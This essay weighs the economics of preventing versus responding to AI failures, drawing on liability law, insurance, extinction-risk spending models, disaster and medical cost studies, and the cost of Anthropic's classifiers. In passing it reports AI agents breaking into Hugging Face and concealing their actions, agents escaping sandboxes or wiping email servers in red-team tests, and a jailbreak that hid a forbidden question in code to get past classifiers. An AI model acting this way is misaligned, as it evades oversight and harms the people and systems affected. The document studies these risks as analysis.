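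A company will therefore take too little care if *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*. A regulator doesn't have that problem, but it cannot see each company's *h*, so it has to set one standard for all companies.

In his numerical example, accidents at different companies would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best single rule makes each company spend $86.12 on care, which is right for a company that would do $55,000 of harm, too much for those that would do less and too little for those that would do more. Liability does better than this rule if companies have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, but worse if they have $60,000 and a 50% chance.

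It is often best to combine a spending rule with liability. In the $80,000 case, the required spending can then drop to $70, because the fear of lawsuits makes most companies spend more than that. But when companies have little to lose, liability doesn't make them spend more, so prevention depends entirely on the rule. Rules are also more valuable if the regulator knows of a danger that companies underestimate.

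### Can liability make AI developers careful?

Liability should work fairly well for everyday AI failures, but not for catastrophes. If an agent pays a forged invoice, the victim knows whom to blame and the company can usually afford the refund. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. The damages would come to $10 trillion at $10 million a life, a common figure in US policy.

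Victims may also be unable to trace the harm, especially if it came from an open-weight model. But developers know far more about their models than officials do, which, by Shavell's reasoning, favours liability.

Ketan Ramakrishnan disputes even that advantage in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Society relies on frontier developers to discover the dangers of their own models, but he argues that liability can weaken their incentive to do so. A company that documents a danger and releases the model anyway may well be easier to sue than one that never investigated. Ramakrishnan therefore calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce risks.

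The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability instead of ordinary negligence. Under negligence law, victims have to show that the developer was careless, which roughly means that it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for a catastrophe caused by its AI however careful it had been, much as companies that use explosives do. This would remove arguments about reasonable care, but a bankrupt developer still couldn't pay.

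Several proposals aim to make more money available to pay for damages. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes making frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot cover. Each company would then have a reason to care how safely its competitors work, although a careful company might have to pay for damage caused by a reckless one.

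Insurance could also help, because it turns a rare loss into a yearly bill. In the running example, a fairly priced policy for the full $10 billion would cost $500 million a year without prevention and $200 million with it. The developer would therefore pay $100 million for prevention to save $300 million in premiums. This is why Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance and prevention can go together, while insurance tends to replace measures that reduce the size of a loss (Courbage, 2001, *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*).

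However, if the insurer can't see how careful the developer is, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does. Insurance then usually discourages prevention, according to a passage from Ehrlich and Becker quoted by Healthcare Economist. Economists call this moral hazard.

A $10 billion policy may also be hard to buy. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance cannot handle the most extreme AI risks and suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and earn interest on it, but they would lose the money if the catastrophe happened. That would guarantee some compensation, but far less than $10 trillion.

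Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argues against expanding liability now. He says that different rules in each US state would hold back innovation and hurt smaller developers, and that the norms of AI are too new for courts to apply existing law. Weil (2025) replies in *The case for AI liability* that suspending state rules would leave nothing in their place. The concern about small developers is fair, but a bill limited to catastrophic harm by frontier models would hardly affect them.

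Another Lawfare article argues that liability has an important but secondary role, and that regulation would probably be better if governments could have only one. For catastrophes, this follows directly from Shavell's model, since the harm far exceeds what the developer could pay. For smaller harms, there is less reason to give up liability, and no reason to delay using it until new regulation is in place.

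### How much is it worth spending against extinction?

Liability gives no incentive at all to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates what society should spend instead. In his model, society divides its income, *y*, between consumption and an amount *x* that reduces the risk of extinction. It chooses *x* to maximise:

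*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*

Here *u* is the benefit from consumption now and *V* is the value of people's remaining lives. β discounts the future slightly, and δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction at the end of the period. Spending should rise until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would if consumed.

Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk, with falling returns:

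δ(*x*) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−α*x*)

Without spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α measures how effective the spending is. The baseline risk is 1% after ten years, and half of it is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The calculation values an American life at $10 million, about 180 times yearly consumption per person, and gives no weight to future generations.

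| Assumption | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In 65.1% of the simulations it was worth spending at least 1%, but in 33.1% the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or the money did too little to reduce it. He compares these figures with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he accepts that this may not have been the right amount.

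### Checking Jones's numbers

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life, $10 million. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. This spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person.

The March 2025 version of the model appears to mix two units of time. It uses income over ten years to measure spending but income over one year to measure the value of a life, which makes that value ten times too high. The best amount of spending depends on the risk multiplied by the value of a life, so dividing the value by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. With consistent units, the best amount would be 15.8% for a 10% risk, 8.3% for a 5% risk, and zero for the baseline risk of 1%.

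The risk could be higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But these are opinions about something that has never happened. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, when it might have incentives to help them. That would lower the estimate for AI acting on its own, but not for Jones's other scenario, in which someone uses AI to design a deadly virus.

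Jones's more modest claim, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified, is easy to test in dollars. It would cost about $8,500 per person over ten years. At $10 million a life, it has to lower the probability of extinction by 0.085 percentage points to break even. If half of the risk is removable, as in the baseline, the benefits per person are:

| Risk without spending | If a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk | If it would remove a tenth |
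|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3,300 | $500 |
| 5% | $16,700 | $2,600 |
| 10% | $33,500 | $5,200 |

Spending 1% of GDP passes the test only in the middle column, and only if the risk is above about 2.5%. If the money is as ineffective as in the last column, the spending fails even at a 10% risk. Giving weight to future generations would raise every figure in the table. For example, doubling the value of survival would lower the break-even risk to about 1.3%, but would still not justify the spending at a 1% risk.

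Other economists reach a much higher figure by assuming that the spending eliminates the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner compare a future with risky AI to one in which a good outcome is certain but costs a share of consumption every year. They find that even at a 1% risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption. They also assume that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, which makes survival far more valuable than in Jones's model.

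They conclude that the world greatly underinvests in AI safety, which now receives close to zero percent of GDP. That may be true, but the amount people would pay to eliminate a risk doesn't show what a programme that only reduces it is worth. Justifying a particular budget would also require evidence of how much the programme lowers the risk. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones cannot say exactly what the right number is.

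## What do measured costs from AI and other fields show?

Prevention has repaid its cost several times over in some fields but rarely saved money in others. By one well-known estimate, disaster preparedness returns $15 per dollar spent, while most preventive medicine adds to health spending. Much of this difference comes from what researchers count as a benefit and which projects they study. Frontier AI developers have published the running costs of a few safeguards but very little about what failures cost.

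### Building codes and disaster grants

The US National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) is a 619-page estimate of what Americans save by protecting buildings against floods, storms, earthquakes and wildfires. It uses benefit-cost ratios, which divide the losses avoided by the cost of avoiding them. The institute's *Mitigation Saves* (2020) summarises the results:

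| Measure | Cost | Losses avoided | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting recent building codes, per year of new construction | $1bn | $13bn | 11:1 |
| Building to stricter standards than the code, per year of new construction | $4bn | $16bn | 4:1 |
| Strengthening existing private buildings | $520bn | $2,200bn | 4:1 |
| Strengthening utilities and transport | $0.6bn | $2.5bn | 4:1 |
| Federal grants over 23 years | $27bn | $160bn | 6:1 |

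The averages hide a wide spread. Strengthening existing buildings against earthquakes returns 13:1, but against wildfire the ratio may be as low as 2:1.

Most of these savings are forecasts. Analysts can look up the price of a stronger roof, but they have to estimate how many storms will hit it and assume how long the building will stand. EESI's *It's Payback Time* notes that the 2018 edition assumed 75 years instead of 50.

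Some sponsors had an interest in high ratios. Earlier editions received money from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which awards many of the grants, and from the International Code Council, which publishes the codes. Another contributor, an insurers' institute, runs one of the stricter building standards in the study.

Reported savings can also include the value placed on preventing harm to people. Federal grants against wind damage cost $13.6 billion and should avoid $70 billion of losses, about 5:1. But $62 billion of that is the value placed on avoided deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress, and the other $8 billion is benefits such as undamaged property. The grants are a good way to save lives, but they return only about 59 cents in other savings for each dollar spent. Flood rules for new buildings, by contrast, cost $90 million for each year of construction and avoid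 $470 million of property damage alone, so they would be worthwhile even if they saved no lives.

### What preparedness saved in American counties

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, used records of actual spending and damage. They compared US counties over several presidential terms, allowing for each county's usual level of damage and for changes that affected the whole country. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over the previous two terms went with 0.105% less damage in the current one. They converted this into dollars:

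1% of preparedness spending = 1% × $670 million = $6.7 million

Damage avoided = 0.105% × $47 billion ≈ $49.4 million

Return = $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 per dollar

That covers only one four-year term. Flood defences last longer, so Healy and Malhotra added the benefits in later terms, assuming 4% interest and 6% wear a year. Each term's benefit is worth about 68% of the previous term's, which brings the total to about $15.

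The study's category of preparedness includes flood defences, which prevent damage, as well as emergency planning and firefighter training, which improve the response. When the researchers separated out the response spending, the estimate for the remaining spending hardly changed, and they concluded that the remaining spending had reduced the damage. This is one of the few studies to compare the two kinds of spending. However, total disaster damage may not capture much of what firefighters achieve, such as rescuing people.

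Governments also didn't hand out the money at random. If a county built a levee and tightened its planning rules in the same years, the levee's estimated benefit would include some of the benefit of the rules.

### Voters reward relief

Healy and Malhotra also found that when relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. They estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on the vote.

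Voters' preference for money paid to them personally explains these results better than short-sightedness does. Voters rewarded direct payments, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris. The results were also similar when Healy and Malhotra looked only at spending in the year before an election, which is evidence against short-sightedness.

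If voters treat AI the same way, politicians will gain more by compensating the victims of a failure than by paying for tests that might have prevented it. The resulting underspending on prevention would leave cheap, effective measures undone, so the next dollar spent on it could have an unusually high return.

### Do late software fixes cost more?

Many software engineers believe a mistake costs far more to fix the longer it stays in a program. Barry Boehm popularised the idea in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), using data from companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. In large projects, the cost of a fix appeared to rise about a hundredfold before the software was delivered.

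*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of the claim that delayed issues are harder to resolve to Boehm's book or his related work. One later paper listed nine studies in support, but only Boehm's used real project data, and four entries were fictitious examples.

They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged the minutes they spent on each task and the defects they fixed. The typical (median) fix took about the same time whenever it happened:

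| Where the mistake arose | Fixed in the first review | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

Only one comparison showed a statistically significant increase in the time needed to fix a mistake. Planning mistakes took 8 minutes to fix when developers found them in an early review and 24 minutes when they found them while testing individual components.

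These results are strong evidence against a hundredfold rise in the time needed to fix mistakes in projects like these, but they don't rule out a smaller rise. Requirements mistakes that survived until integration testing, when developers combine the parts of a program, took 33 minutes to fix, about two and a half times as long as those caught early. The individual times varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant.

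The projects were also mostly small, with a median team size of six or seven, and all used a development method promoted by the employer of two of the authors. Menzies and colleagues argue that the method mainly improves record-keeping, but teams that choose it may be unusually disciplined. Most importantly, their data end before customers receive the software. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported that fixes after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as earlier fixes in large projects, but they did not publish the data needed to check these figures.

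The dispute matters less for AI than it first appears, because both sides are measuring the cost of repair. The main reason to find a dangerous fault early is to avoid the harm it does, even if the repair never becomes more expensive. If the invoice agent misreads decimal points, an engineer might need 15 minutes to correct the fault whether before or after release, but after release the agent may already have paid £42,000 instead of £420. Similarly, CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes, but most of the cost fell on customers whose computers had crashed.

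### Does preventive medicine save money?

*Does Preventive Care Save Money?* (Cohen, Neumann and Weinstein, 2008) found that some preventive health measures save money but the vast majority do not. It used 1,500 published cost-effectiveness estimates, 279 for prevention and 1,221 for treatment, to check a claim by several 2008 US presidential candidates that more preventive care would reduce health spending. Angry Bear's *Measuring costs in health care* quotes the paper's method and conclusion.

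Researchers usually state such results as the cost of one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life in full health. Examples from the article, listed by Medinnovation Blog (2008), show how widely the results vary:

| Measure | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One colonoscopy for men aged 60 to 64 | Prevention | Saves money |
| Intensive tobacco prevention for pupils aged about 12 to 14 | Prevention | $2,300 per QALY |
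| Antibiotics for children with heart disease who need a urinary catheter | Prevention | Costs more and worsens health |
| Cochlear implants for deaf children | Treatment | Saves money |
| A mechanical heart pump instead of intensive drug treatment | Treatment | $900,000 per QALY |
| Surgery at 70 for newly diagnosed prostate cancer, instead of watchful waiting | Treatment | Costs more and worsens health |

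Medical prevention often costs more than it saves because doctors have to treat many people to prevent illness in a few. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people at $100 each and prevents two illnesses that would have cost $30,000 each to treat. It spends $100,000 and saves $60,000, for a net cost of $40,000. If each patient spared gains five healthy years, the clinic has bought ten quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) at $4,000 each, which most people would consider a bargain.

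If an economist values a healthy year at $100,000 and calculates a benefit-cost ratio, as in the disaster research, the $100,000 of spending brings $1.06 million in benefits, a ratio of nearly 11:1. The same screening programme therefore fails to save money but has a ratio as good as that of American building codes. The results from medicine and disaster research conflict much less than they appear to.

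The results also depend on where researchers draw the line between prevention and treatment. Cohen and colleagues class a measure that slows an existing disease, such as an implanted defibrillator for a heart patient, as treatment. Averages for AI would similarly depend on whether researchers classed stopping an agent that had escaped its sandbox but harmed nobody as prevention or response.

### Why the ratios differ

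Most studies examine projects that someone had reason to think were worthwhile. For example, the National Institute of Building Sciences assumes in one hurricane estimate that people strengthen houses only where doing so is most cost-effective. The benefit-cost ratio for strengthening every American house would be lower.

For the same reason, an average return is a poor guide to the return on the next dollar. Healy and Malhotra warn that if governments do the most urgent projects first, the best remaining project will return somewhat less. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the decline. If the same percentage relationship held at higher spending, doubling the budget would cut the return on the next dollar from $7.37 per term to about $3.40. With ten times the budget, it would be about 58 cents per term, or $1.20 over the life of the project. No county data could confirm the relationship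 at that level of spending, but the estimate shows that a ratio of 15:1 doesn't justify unlimited spending.

A discount rate reduces the value of future benefits, because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere. The effect is large for anything that lasts for decades. If a stronger building avoids $1 of damage every year for 75 years, those savings are worth $29.70 today at a 3% rate but only $14.20 at 7%. A benefit-cost ratio of 6:1 at 3% would fall to about 3:1 at 7%. The 6:1 ratio in the institute's *Mitigation Saves* (2019) fact sheet on federal grants is based on the government's cost of borrowing. US budget rules specified 7%, and the institute lists the ethical and economic case for that rate among its open questions.

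Estimates also depend on how likely the disaster was. The brewer Anheuser-Busch spent $11 million strengthening its Los Angeles plant just before the 1994 Northridge earthquake and saved $2 billion, about 182 times what it spent. But people cite this case because the earthquake happened. If the chance of such an earthquake during the plant's life had been 1 in 182, the spending would only have broken even on average.

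Pandemics show how much depends on frequency when severe cases are rare. Charles Jones's figures for COVID-19 allow a rough estimate for the United States. The country gave up nearly 4% of GDP, about $3,400 per person at current incomes. People also faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%, worth $30,000 each if a life is worth $10 million. Suppose a preparedness programme costs $10 per person each year and would reduce both losses by a quarter:

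| How often such a pandemic occurs | Ratio counting lost income only | Ratio counting deaths as well |
|---|---|---|
| Every 50 years | 1.7:1 | 17:1 |
| Every 100 years | 0.9:1 | 8:1 |
| Every 200 years | 0.4:1 | 4:1 |

The one-quarter reduction is a guess, and halving it would halve every ratio. But the programme looks worthwhile in every row if deaths are counted, and in only one row if they are not. An estimate for AI catastrophes would be even more uncertain, because it couldn't draw on a count of past events, as estimates for pandemics can.

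### What Anthropic's safeguards cost

The best public figures for AI concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, AI systems that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

The first version comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In automated tests, a model with the classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a much cheaper system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the two:

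| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing needed to run the model | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |

Most of the compute saving comes from checking conversations in two stages. In one intermediate design, a small classifier screened every conversation and passed about 10% to a larger one that used three times as much compute. If the small classifier uses 1 unit per conversation, the two-stage design uses an average of 1 + 10% × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 units for running the larger classifier on everything. The final version uses even less because its first stage is a probe, which reuses numbers the model has already computed.

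Cunningham and colleagues report that computing costs fell by a factor of 40, which is more than the fall from 23.7% to 1%, because they compare the final system with another intermediate design. That design cost about 50% more than the 2025 version's 23.7%, or roughly 36%, and a fortieth of 36% is 0.9%.

For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, the extra computing would cost $237 million with the 2025 version and about $10 million with the 2026 version. If the failure it wants to prevent would do $10 billion of harm, the 2025 version would have to lower the yearly probability of that failure by about 2.4 percentage points to be worth its computing cost, and the 2026 version by about 0.1. The drop in cost could therefore make the safeguard much easier to justify within a year, even if the danger had not changed.

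Anthropic's own staff made all these measurements. The 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large model, and would probably be higher for a cheaper one. Monitoring AI agents can take much more computing than screening conversations for weapons-related content. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors.

### The cost of a wrongful refusal

Wrongly refusing harmless requests wastes users' time, which the computing bill doesn't include. At 10 million harmless requests a day, the 2025 version would wrongly refuse 38,000 and the 2026 version 5,000. If each refusal wasted $1 worth of a user's time, the yearly cost would fall from about $13.9 million to $1.8 million. Refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly among users. A biologist could get several in an afternoon, while someone who asks for recipes may never get one.

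Developers can release a model sooner if they accept more wrongful refusals. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company made Fable 5's safeguards cautious so that it could release the model safely and quickly. The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the user then gets an answer from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This figure includes requests that deserved to be blocked and counts sessions rather than requests, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* adds that starting with a very broad biology classifier let people use the model while the company kept refining the classifier.

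Whether this was worthwhile depends on the cost of a week's delay, which Anthropic has not disclosed. A delay can easily cost more than the safeguard. If a new model would bring in $10 million a day, a six-week delay would forgo $420 million of revenue during that time, although the developer might recover some of it later.

### Testing, staff and the July break-in

Testing by outsiders seems cheap in comparison. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the first classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. At $100 an hour, that would be about $470,000. This effort did not directly test the version Anthropic later judged practical, which refused far fewer requests than the prototype. The 2026 version went through more than 1,700 hours of testing,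 or more than $170,000 at the same rate. Neither figure includes the salaries of the researchers who built the classifiers, which may well have cost more than the testing.

Even less has been published about the costs of the 2026 incidents. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that the July break-in was costing OpenAI millions. A machine-written news summary, *OpenAI faces significant costs and scrutiny following Hugging Face hacking incident* (2026), puts the investigation at three million hours of chip time, worth $4 million to $15 million depending on the hardware. The summary gives no calculation, so the range is only rough.

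Fortune adds that OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget instead of buying more. That would still leave less for research. Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

The full cost must be higher, because it would include the training that OpenAI paused, the time of Hugging Face's staff, and the work of the other organisations that had to check their systems. If a pause left 100,000 chips idle for two weeks at £2 an hour each, it would cost about £67 million, several times the reported cost of the investigation. OpenAI has not said how many chips stood idle or what other work they did.

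No known study measures the ratio of prevention costs to response costs for frontier AI. Anthropic has published the running cost of a safeguard and the share of attacks it blocks, but nobody knows how many of those attacks would have led to real harm. For the July break-in, part of the response cost is known, but there is no estimate of what prevention would have cost. Dividing one company's safeguard costs by another's investigation costs would not give a meaningful ratio.

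A developer could start by measuring the ratio for minor failures. It might apply a new check to half of its agents, chosen at random, and record for both groups how often they broke a rule, how long staff spent responding and what damage followed. Such a trial would need many agents and fairly common failures, so it could provide little evidence about catastrophes.

### Which fields are most like AI?

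The evidence from other fields is most useful when the failures have similar features:

| Failure | How often it happens | Whether people can undo the harm | How fast the harm develops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault found before release | Constantly | Almost always | The harm has not started |
| Diseases that preventive medicine targets | Millions of cases | Sometimes | Usually over years |
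| Flood, storm or earthquake | Often in a large country, rarely in one place | Buildings can be replaced, but deaths are permanent | Minutes to days |
| Severe pandemic | Perhaps once in several decades | Mostly not | Cases can double within days |

Everyday AI failures, such as paying a forged invoice, most resemble the conditions that preventive medicine targets. They happen often enough to measure, and a check has to inspect many harmless payments to catch a bad one. Some checks will save money, others will be worth their cost without saving any, and a few will do more harm than good. The average over all checks would do little to help a company choose among them.

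A break-in to other companies' systems by an AI agent develops much faster than most diseases and may cause damage that engineers can't reverse. Floods and storms are a closer comparison because they also develop quickly and can cause lasting damage. But engineers can use decades of rainfall records to design a levee, while an AI developer may replace its model within months. The new model may fail at a different rate, and its safeguards may cost a different amount.

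The worst AI catastrophes would most resemble severe pandemics, because both are rare, can spread by copying and would be largely irreversible. The estimated return on preventing such events depends mainly on their assumed probability and the value given to lives. Better data on the cost of safeguards would not settle either of these.

AI also differs from natural disasters in that attackers search for gaps in a safeguard, as did the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The measured return on a safeguard could therefore fall over time. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 classifiers, including one that split a forbidden question into pieces and hid them across a computer program. A safeguard's success rate in its first year may overstate its success rate in its third, unless the developer keeps paying to improve it.

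## When is it better to wait, learn and respond?

It is better to wait when failures are likely to be small, visible and reversible, because each one shows which precautions are worth paying for. Some writers think most AI failures are like this. In the meantime, they would rather spend money on coping with whatever goes wrong than on trying to predict it.

### Learning by trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two strategies, which he called anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. Resilience means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them.

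Wildavsky thought it made sense to try to prevent dangers that people understand well. But he argued that people usually can't foresee which of countless possible failures will happen, so a society that tries to prevent them all will spend much of its money on failures that would never have happened. It will also learn less, because companies that may try only what they already know to be safe never make the small errors that would teach them to avoid large ones.

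He added that richer societies are generally safer, since they can afford sturdier houses and better hospitals. A precaution that holds back growth or invention can therefore lead to more deaths. Suppose a new AI model would help to find a drug that saves 10,000 people a year. Delaying the model by a year for more testing would result in 10,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented. To prevent as many deaths on average, the delay would have to make a disaster that kills a million people less likely by one percentage point.

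Tests of AI agents support Wildavsky's claim about foresight. The economist V. Anantha Nageswaran, in *AI does not know what it doesn’t know*, describes an experiment in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and shell access. They succeeded in 11 cases. Agents disclosed medical records and wiped email servers, and nobody had predicted these failures. Nageswaran concludes that developers should be more cautious, not that they should wait. The researchers learned by trial and error, but from a limited number of agents that they were deliberately trying to break. Experiments like this can teach some of the lessons Wildavsky expected from trial and error before failures harm the public.

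The main objection to Wildavsky is that people must survive an error to learn from it, so his strategy fails for irreversible catastrophes. Lessons from one accident may also not apply to the next. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly linked parts, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresees. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects the same of AI agents. If Jackson is right, prevention will miss some failures, as Wildavsky thought, but the next accident may come from a different combination of faults.

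Jackson regards today's minor AI incidents as a possible sign that people are learning, but warns that learning this way could become too harmful to bear. He argues that a country's success with AI depends on the benefits left after subtracting its losses from failures. Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion a year to incidents. Another starts two years later and gains the same amount, but loses only $10 billion a year. The latecomer catches up six years after the first country started, when both have net gains of $360 billion. This supports Wildavsky's preference for resilience, but weakens his argument that precautions make a society poorer.

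### Collingridge's dilemma

People who wait may learn what to change only when it has become too hard to change, a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can alter it easily but don't know what needs altering. In the early days of the motor car, for example, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. By the time people know what to alter, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that any change is slow and expensive.

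Whether to act early depends partly on how many dangers seem possible. Suppose guarding against each possible danger costs £1 million before release, while correcting a known problem afterwards costs £10 million, including the harm done by then. If only one of five possible dangers is real, guarding against all five costs £5 million, which is cheaper than waiting. If only one of 20 is real, guarding against them all costs £20 million, so it is cheaper to wait and correct the one that appears.

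Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to reverse. If rollback and fallback services cut the cost of a later correction to £3 million, waiting becomes cheaper even with five possible dangers. But someone has to pay for these tools before a failure happens, so his advice is an argument for preparing in advance.

AI products can spread widely within days, as Fable 5 did, but a developer can still withdraw a model it hosts. Collingridge's dilemma is much more serious for open weights, because the developer gives up control just as it begins to learn how strangers use the model.

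### How slowly does AI spread?

The slower AI spreads, the more time people have to learn from its failures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that its economic and social effects will take decades. They rely on four main premises:

- A new AI method has little effect until companies turn it into products and people change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.
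- AI spreads most slowly where errors are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.
- Many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.
- The risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it.

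Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience over limits on who can build or obtain powerful models. They argue that a model often has too little information to identify a harmful request. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may not show whether the email is for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords). Email filters and staff training work against phishing whichever model the criminal used. Limits on access also concentrate AI in a few companies, so a single leak or a flaw in one model can affect everyone.

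They also reject cost-benefit calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events from which to estimate it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if there were none. This seems right, because poor estimates are a reason to distrust an exact budget for prevention but don't show that the budget should be small.

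### How the premises fared in 2026

The premise that economic change would be slow has held up fairly well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who worries more than they do about AI's dangers but agrees with them about jobs. He pointed to average economic growth and unemployment below 5%. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan still expects the transformation to take decades.

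But some companies are adopting AI agents faster than they are developing safeguards. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter said they used agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

Average use may also be the wrong measure. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that the users who matter most are AI developers, governments and armed forces. The incidents of 2026 support this view about developers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a company testing its own models, so the caution of hospitals and banks made no difference. Slow adoption also doesn't protect anyone from criminals because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI to cause harm.

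They revised their position in September 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI's hacking abilities could improve. But they think the incidents support their claim that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still far from causing serious harm. OpenAI's agents were also poor at hiding what they had done.

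Kapoor and Narayanan now want developers to invest urgently in control, meaning measures outside the model that limit what it can do. Much of this, such as a secure sandbox, is prevention. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore disagree less than before with people who favour prevention, at least about developers' own agents, but they still oppose restricting access to AI as the main defence against misuse.

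### Adapting before everyone has the model

Developers can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but seldom for long. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, a $100 million model would cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. Far more people could then build one, and some would leave out the safeguards.

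Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing the ability or who has it. They divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy. If a criminal uses AI to write phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, the company could take these steps:

| Kind of adaptation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the harmful use harder or less attractive | Keep staff names and addresses private |
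| Defence | Makes the harmful use less likely to succeed | Train staff to spot false emails, and let very few people open secret files |
| Remedy | Limits the damage after the attack succeeds | Store some false documents, so that a buyer can't trust the stolen ones |

Avoidance and defence are mostly prevention, and even remedy requires someone to plant the false documents beforehand. Adaptation therefore also requires preparation, though of a different kind. Bernardi and colleagues present it as a complement to limits on AI, much as countries adapt to climate change while also cutting emissions.

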